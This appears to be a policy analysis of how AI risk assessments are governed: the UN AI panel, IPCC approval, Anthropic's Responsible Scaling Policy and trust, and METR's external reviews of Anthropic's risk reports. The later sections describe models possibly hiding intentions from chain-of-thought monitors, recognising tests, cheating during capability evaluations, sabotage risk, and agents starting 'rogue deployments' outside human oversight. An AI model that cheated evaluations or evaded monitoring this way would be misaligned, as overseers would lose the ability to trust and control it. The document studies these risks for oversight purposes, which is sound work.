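Assessors who stay too far from a decision may do careful work that doesn't help with it. The US Food and Drug Administration once asked a board of three independent scientists to settle a dispute over the safety of aspartame, an artificial sweetener. The process took over a year, partly because the parties argued about who should sit on the board. The board concluded that the agency should not approve aspartame, but the agency's commissioner rejected this. He questioned the scientists' reasoning and said they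 had misinterpreted the legal test for approving a food additive.

The committee answered that assessors should know which options the decision-maker is considering, so that they can estimate the risk under each. This is still assessment as long as they don't recommend one. In the invented hacking case, an assessor could give the chief executive the estimated chance of a serious break-in if the company releases the model now, restricts it to security firms or waits three weeks.

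The International AI Safety Report is written for dozens of governments, so it can't address each of their decisions individually. It does discuss how well different safeguards work, noting, for example, that a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. That helps a minister who is thinking about open models in general, but one who has to decide about a particular model within days needs an assessment written for that decision.

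### How governments approve the climate panel's summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also avoids telling governments what to do, but it gives them much more control over its wording. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes how scientists draft a summary for policymakers, which member governments then approve by consensus. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, delegates from 195 nations spent a week in March 2023 going through one summary line by line, and large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened it. *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023) reported that the session ended more than 48 hours late. Governments accept the full scientific chapters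 behind a summary without discussing each line, but the IPCC (2024) allows later changes to keep the chapters consistent with the summary, so the negotiated wording can affect them too. Approval also makes governments responsible for the text, and *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) argues that it gives them a sense of ownership. A country that has agreed to every line will find it harder to dismiss the result later than one that only nominated an adviser to Bengio's panel.

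### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, follows the same rule against recommendations. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel is to record scientific disagreements as well as agreement. It has 40 members, and a July 2025 draft of the founding resolution (United Nations, 2025) specified that they would serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments.

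The UN panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and Inter Press Service (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The panel has to report every year, while the climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each full assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that long cycles, though notoriously slow, allow a thorough review of drafts. The UN panel can also publish short briefs between reports, which could give a minister newer evidence during a crisis but get less scientific scrutiny.

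The UN panel's preliminary report warns of nearly the same dilemma as Bengio's report, that governments need solid evidence to regulate AI but research can't keep up with the technology. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because, according to Gulf Daily News, Bengio also co-chairs the panel.

At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres did give policy advice, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He did so in his own speech, so a government that disagreed with him could still use the panel's assessment.

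## Anthropic: how a risk report reaches the chief executive, the board and the trust

Anthropic puts assessment and decision in the same document, a combination the UN panel avoids. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report in which it estimates how dangerous its models are and explains why it is going ahead. The rules for writing and approving these reports are in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, which dates from September 2023. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The last, version 3.4, took effect on July 8.

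### What a risk report covers

Each report has to cover at least four threats. The first is that AI might help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is that it might help them make new ones. The third is that an AI system with access to sensitive work might sabotage it, and the fourth is that AI might speed up research so much that it disrupts international security. For each threat, staff describe the test results and safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. They then judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

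In the report, Anthropic must also describe any safeguards it has changed since the last one, and say whether its earlier decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. Before the Iraq war, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had no similar routine for reviewing its past work.

Anthropic does not publish a risk report with each new model. Each report covers the models that were in public use on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, so customers may have been using some of them for months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. Risk reports are therefore more like regular safety inspections than permits for individual releases, although executives also use them to decide on future development.

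### From the draft to the chief executive

The policy sets out four steps.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Anthropic's own specialists | Assess the risks and write the report |
| Criticism | Other staff, and usually some outside experts | Look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Read the report and the criticism, judge whether the assessment is adequate, and decide on development and release |
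| Notification | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also approves releases between reports, reviews major contracts and decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear.

The most useful safeguard in this procedure is that the internal criticism goes to the board and the trust with the report. Anthropic says it may revise a draft when a colleague finds a fault, but it doesn't promise to. Even if it leaves the draft unchanged, directors and trustees should learn of the objection. By contrast, members of the Joint Intelligence Committee apparently did not learn of Brian Jones's objection to the Iraq dossier.

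The policy does not require the drafters to answer each objection. A director who receives 40 pages of comments may be unable to tell which ones the drafters addressed. Anthropic could attach a list of the serious objections, with the reply to each and any resulting change to the text. The list would also show whether the critics influence the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. The chapter includes an unusual section in which Claude reviews the assessment. This review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it isn't independent, because Claude is the model being assessed. Anthropic's scaling policy warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

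### When the board and the trust must approve

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can together approve a report without anyone else's approval, unless Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what its competitors are doing.

Suppose five companies sell models that give a criminal the same help in making a weapon. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would achieve nothing, because the criminal would use one of the other four. But if all five withdrew their models, the criminal would lose the help. An argument that a company's models add little to the danger other models already pose is called a marginal risk analysis. Such an analysis can be correct for each company even when the models together put the public in serious danger.

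If Anthropic argues as part of its case that the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument "plays a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

It is sensible to require more approval here. Accepting a high risk because rivals would impose it anyway is a value judgement, and the chief executive has a commercial interest in the answer. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether this argument played a major role. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could put more emphasis on the model's safeguards. Having a committee of directors decide how large a role the argument played would make it harder to avoid the vote this way.

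### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of other people the company's conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main addition to the public benefit corporation form. The trust is a small group of trustees who, according to Anthropic (2026), own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

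The trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

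The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do so, which would be slow and very public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

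Until April 2026, the trust therefore had a drastic power over the board but few ways to question a particular report. Version 3.2 of the scaling policy, which took effect on April 29, gave it three more practical ones:

- It can ask for an external review of a risk report, or of part of one.
- Anthropic needs its approval when choosing external reviewers.
- Anthropic must brief it regularly, including on model training, test results and safeguards.

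The first power matters most because trustees who doubt an assessment can now get a second opinion without threatening to replace anyone. They may need one, because the trust's known members are distinguished mainly in other fields. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. By the bank supervisors' test for effective challenge, its members have the independence and some of the influence they need, but they have to rely on others for much of the technical competence.

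All three powers come from a policy that the board can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust cannot veto a change that weakens its role, although directors might hesitate to approve such a change because the trust can remove most of them.

### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic wants external review to become normal, and METR has published reviews of company risk assessments. But Anthropic's policy requires a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted".

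A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean achieving two years of such gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

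Version 3.4 made this second route narrower. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate, since ninefold growth is two years of progress at threefold a year, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because overall progress had not accelerated. The company argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement, and that in this case the trend might just continue. That is a reasonable definition of runaway improvement, but a poor test of whether a report needs an outside reader, because the model in this example would be doing a great deal of the company's research.

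Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary, says the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If the threshold for automating AI research was the reason, the first of the two conditions for compulsory review is now met.

The second condition holds if the redactions prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this condition. Anthropic may redact a public report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from attackers, among other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to explain each one briefly.

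Reviewers see much more, because Anthropic may withhold from them only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Since July it has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, provided at least one sees each section. This protects secrets and lets specialists review what they know best, but a reviewer who sees only the biology section can't notice if its assumptions contradict the security section.

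Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals must not have close personal ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. Read literally, this would allow a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers.

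Anthropic also proposes the reviewers, though the trust can reject them. The trust could get closer to the random assignment used in Gujarat by drawing up its own list of reviewers and choosing from it.

The timetable is the review's main weakness. Suppose the chief executive approves a report on June 1 and sends it to the board and trust that day. Anthropic must give it to the reviewers by June 8, and will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days, by July 8. The comments could therefore appear more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later. Even then, the chief executive could decide before reading the review.

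Reviewers must comment on the report's evidence and reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions are justified. They may not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This gives them far more control over publication than an evaluator whose results appear only in a developer's system card.

### How staff can report a breach

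Anthropic's employees can provide another check. The company shares the unredacted report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report. Anthropic says it made the change because the company has grown and some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely. The change also means that fewer people could notice if the public version left out something important.

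Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose a recipient from a group that includes the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly of any substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk.

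In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a separate reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

These channels are for reporting broken rules. An employee who thinks the drafters followed every step but still underestimated a risk has no breach to report, and must rely on the internal criticism that accompanies the risk report. The outside firm that reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year also checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

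Anthropic has admitted to procedural failures before. In October 2024 it said it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it had set the rule, found the breach, judged its importance and relaxed the rule itself.

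### One document for assessment and decision

Anthropic partly follows the National Research Council committee's advice to assess a risk before deciding what to do about it. Its risk report discusses the size of each risk separately from whether the benefits justify it, so a reader can accept the company's assessment of a risk but reject its judgment that the benefits justify it. The company also promises to acknowledge a serious risk even when its own models add little to it.

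But the same two executives approve both parts together. If the draft describes a risk as high and the chief executive wants to proceed, he can accept the risk openly or conclude that the assessment needs more work. The Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the assessment before anyone writes the case for going ahead, and Anthropic could record any later change to the assessment. This would take little effort and would show whether the decision had influenced the assessment.

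Under Anthropic's previous policy, crossing a threshold could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that its methods for ruling this out were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the implied promise to pause.

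Anthropic rewrote the policy on the grounds that a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind and let the least careful ones set the pace. Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the new policy but came to prefer an honest account of the risk to a promise they doubted the company would keep. They have a point about honesty, because assessors have less reason to avoid an alarming finding if it doesn't automatically stop a release. But executives can also more easily accept such a finding and go ahead anyway. Whether they do now depends much more on who can overrule them.

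### A board that hears afterwards

In most cases the board and trust can only react. They can question the executives, ask for changes before the next release or, as a last resort, replace people. Executives need to act faster than a part-time board can meet, and they understand the models better. Similarly, Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ask the board to approve its tests in advance because the best tests changed too often.

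This is a good argument against sending every release to the board, but not against sending the few that matter most. Williams and Freund suggest that the board should have to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. This rule would apply even when Anthropic made no argument about its competitors.

The board also partly overlaps with the management it oversees. Chief executive Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board has set up a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. The scaling policy gives this committee no role in approving risk reports.

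Commercial pressure on the chief executive, the board and the trust is likely to grow. Anthropic became publicly traded on November 19, 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who could refuse when profit and safety conflict. For an ordinary risk report, the policy gives the responsibility for refusing first to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* proposes that AI developers employ internal auditors to check whether their risk management works. Internal auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, so they could give directors their own source of information. Schuett argues that they could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

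At Anthropic, such a team could check whether the drafters had left out an inconvenient test or ignored a serious objection, and report its findings to the safety and risk committee before the chief executive decided. Unlike an external reviewer with 30 days, it could work all year with full access. But its members would be employees, probably with shares, and would need skills that the company's research teams also want. The team would complement outside reviewers, or the embedded evaluators from Accenture, but could not replace them.

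### Other companies' frameworks

Williams and Freund say eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned internal councils to review its response plans, and Meta's, from the same month, left release decisions to a leadership team. Neither described a body like Anthropic's trust.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. They estimated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so its score for Anthropic doesn't reflect the risk reports, the weaker commitment to pause or the trust's new powers.

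## METR's published reviews of company risk assessments

Anthropic's policy seldom requires it to let outsiders review a risk report, but the company has invited several reviews anyway, most of them from the non-profit METR. METR published three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, and two more that autumn. It also explained how it had worked and what control Anthropic had over the text.

A reviewer reads the company's own argument about risk, asks for the evidence behind it and judges whether the argument holds, rather than testing the model. This can expose bad reasoning that no test would reveal. But the company decides which risks to discuss, so a reviewer who looks only at the document may miss a danger the company overlooked.

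### How METR grades an argument

METR picks out a report's main claims and judges each one in three ways:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether the company explains its evidence clearly, or leaves gaps that it could easily fill.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the company is realistic about the strength of its evidence.
- **Agreement:** whether METR thinks there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or anywhere else.

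METR also lists the issues it finds and grades each one by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim, but the main conclusion still holds. A critical issue probably affects the main conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews.

This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR's grade for a fault depends partly on whether it believes the company's conclusion. If a company argues badly for a conclusion that METR has other reasons to believe, METR will grade the faults as significant at worst. A director who checks only for critical issues will learn what METR thinks of the risk, but not whether the company assessed it well.

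### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the risk that AI might automate scientific research. Such a model might help someone develop a dangerous technology, or speed up AI research beyond what people could manage. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe of this kind. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examines that argument in detail.

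Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic knows AI research better than other fields and uses it as an early sign of what models can do elsewhere, so it considered the risk low in every field. But the model scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for the results to show what it couldn't do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

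The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven employees chose "unlikely", the lowest available answer, which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Three said replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

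This was inaccurate. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but the person still hadn't answered "no". METR suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

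Even 16 clear answers of "unlikely" would have been weak evidence, because an employee who thought the chance of crossing the threshold was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 had privately estimated 40%. By contrast, Britain's probability yardstick divides the range below 50% into four expressions. METR recommended adding an answer for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

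Anthropic also followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk, though some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may have misread the question too. American bank supervisors had noticed the same one-sided checking among users of financial models. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, an employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a direct message than to tick a box.

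The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read in its title and opening line that their answers would help to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more worried about whether employees could answer accurately at all. METR had found in its own randomised trials on programmers' productivity that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that employees could estimate the best possible performance of a model they had hardly used.

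Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. One is that Anthropic had not explained why AI would automate AI research before other fields, such as dangerous biology. METR thought this order was probably right but wanted an argument for it, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate the other fields itself.

The other objection is that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. Imagine a ten-week project in which people spend one week deciding what to study and nine weeks on engineering, experiments and analysis. If AI could do the nine weeks' work in a day, the project would take little more than a week. A shortage of computing power might reduce the gain. But Anthropic could miss a speedup of this size because it asks only whether AI could replace a researcher entirely.

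The updated version of the review gives these grades to the main claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
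| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agrees |

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR could still agree because it had evidence that Anthropic had not used in the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by then the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. In the original version of the review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report.

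An example with invented numbers illustrates how little the survey may have contributed. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do a researcher's job. If it can't, a survey like this has a 95% chance of finding no employee who thinks it can. If it can, the survey still has a 60% chance of finding no such employee, because the answers are so broad and the company questions the alarming ones. That result should lower the reader's estimate only to about 14%. Suppose also that a model with this ability would have just a 5% chance of going months without a credible public report of it. If those months pass without one, the estimate falls below 1%. The reader now has good reason to be confident that the model lacks the ability, but most of that confidence comes from the public's experience with the model, not from the survey.

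However, nobody had that experience when Anthropic released the model. METR's agreement in May therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't show that the company had enough evidence for it in February. Developers cannot wait for months of public use before deciding whether to release a model, and a model they use only internally will never provide this evidence.

Anthropic privately gave METR more evidence than it published, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes and details of how staff used it. METR found this evidence meaningful but still needed evidence from outside the company. Without that, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and graded some issues as critical if the answers were unconvincing. A board would need to hear both METR's agreement, which is good news about Opus 4.6, and its criticism, which is a warning that the same method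 might not work on a more capable model.

### Seven weeks and two versions

The appendix to the review gives its timetable:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Anthropic gave a small METR team non-public evidence, which the team could discuss with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. |
| March 25 | METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements. |
| April 14 | METR sent a draft of the review. |
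| April 27 | METR sent two finished versions. |

METR needed more than seven weeks to review one section of a risk report, while Anthropic's policy allows about 30 days for the external reviews it requires. A larger team could work faster, but much of METR's work was asking questions and waiting for answers, which extra staff wouldn't speed up much.

METR wrote the first version about the risk report as it then stood. In the second, it removed two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct them. One was the significant issue about the employee who never answered. The other was a minor issue about wording. Anthropic had slightly overstated the survey result by leaving out the word "modest" when it described the improvements the survey asked about.

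Publishing both versions kept a record of the correction. In the second, METR wrote that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because it assumed the company would correct the miscount. Someone who read only that version might not realise how misleading Anthropic's original presentation was. METR advised readers to use the first version. The expected corrections were also small. Anthropic could fix its description of the survey with a sentence, but it would have had to rerun the survey to fix the survey itself.

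Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a right to check the text, mainly to remove confidential information. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was working on the review, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. This gave Anthropic a reason not to use the veto. The veto could still have influenced the text, because reviewers who know that a company can block their work may soften it before the company asks.

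### What Anthropic changed after the sabotage reviews

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, here meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the first in October 2025 as practice for possible obligations under its scaling policy, according to its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 to be very low but not negligible.

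Anthropic released two reviews with that report, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. The internal reviewers were criticising their own employer's case, but Anthropic published their review, so readers could compare it with METR's. METR received a draft of the internal review early in its work. This probably saved time, but it also made the two reviews less independent, since reviewers who start from someone else's list of faults may look in the same places.

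METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) led to at least one important factual correction. Anthropic monitored Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning it can write out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. If developers penalise a model in training for writing down a bad plan, it may learn to leave the plan out of its chain of thought and follow it anyway. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that pressure from such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

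METR also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview provides very little reassurance, particularly because volunteers may be unusually comfortable with their employer's account.

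An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had resolved some issues by revising its report and others by supplying information, so the published list understates how many METR originally found.

The remaining disagreements were mostly about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed but pointed out that hiding a simple intention might not take complex reasoning, and that the model might recognise a test without saying so in writing. If so, good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

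The second sabotage report, in February 2026, covered the more capable Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly objected that the company's tests for hidden bad intentions might not be sensitive enough, because the model might know when it was being tested. Those tests had also missed some misconduct. For example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 attempts while measuring its abilities, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. This comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models.

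METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic again relied on the survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey might not reveal a dangerous new ability and recommended replacing it with tests that the model could fail.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and sent a revised report three weeks after the review began. METR then removed two of its eight significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic had explained more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage and dealt with METR's complaint that it considered mainly one stage of training as a source of bad goals. In its review of the revised report (METR, 2026), METR still doubted whether the tests were sensitive enough. It had raised a similar doubt the previous October, so Anthropic seems to have found it easier to revise its wording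 than to produce stronger evidence.

Anthropic also left a condition out of its 2026 report. In 2025, it had said its conclusion would apply to later models only if no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more chances to sabotage the developer's research. METR asked Anthropic to restore the condition, but it was still missing from the revised report.

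Readers cannot check some of what METR learned. METR uses a separate label, "resolved by private correspondence", for complaints it withdrew because of confidential information from Anthropic. Private information did not always help the company's case. Anthropic told METR that an experiment measuring how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

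In its March review, METR wrote that all five employees who gave alarming answers had changed them after Anthropic contacted them. METR was repeating the company's summary, even though it was specifically criticising the survey. When it examined the survey more closely during the later review, it learned that one of the five had never changed their answers. An outside reviewer can easily pass on a developer's error if it sees only summaries of the evidence.

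### Four companies in one risk report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR made its own assessment of this risk instead of reviewing a company's. The four companies took part in this trial exercise, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

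Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their full chains of thought. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own evaluations, published research, and a separate project in which it had tested how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents.

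METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It assessed companies instead of particular models and meant to repeat the assessments periodically, so the work did not have to fit into the days before a release. It also covered models that companies were using internally but had not released, which can't be tested through public use.

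METR organised its evidence under means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. "Plausibly" is vague, and a director deciding how much to spend on monitoring would want to know whether it meant 5% or 50%.

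The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. This was a clear improvement on a veto, but METR listed several ways in which the companies could still influence what readers learned:

- A company could withdraw without any public announcement at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.
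- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential details. METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

Companies' right to withdraw quietly could seriously distort a report like this. If six companies joined and the two with the weakest monitoring left after seeing their private results, the public would read only about the four better companies and might take them to be typical. METR probably needed the concession to persuade companies to join an untested exercise, but once companies are used to taking part, METR could insist on naming any that leave.

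The report is also less useful to a government because it does not compare the companies. A minister can learn from it that the industry has a problem, but not which company to contact first. METR attributed some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies, but said it stood by its conclusions.

### Reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covered its models as of July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review and thought it should at least do so next time. Outsiders still reviewed parts of the report. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons under terms that required Anthropic's approval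 to publish.

METR reviewed two other sections. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review. It redacted nothing, and after its comments they made minor changes that did not alter their conclusions.

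METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, returned to the employee survey. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This was a more serious disagreement, because in May METR had agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The review also came nearly four months after the date the risk report covered, and an early warning is much less useful if outsiders can confirm it only that late.

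METR had much better access this time, as part of a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In October, Anthropic had also given up its veto over METR's findings and kept only a right to make redactions, which METR could publicly criticise. The table compares the terms of METR's work since 2025.

| Publication | Company's control over the text | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
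| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Anthropic checked it before publication | None |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Redactions and a veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Redactions and a veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redactions and quiet withdrawal, but no veto | Companies removed some supporting details |
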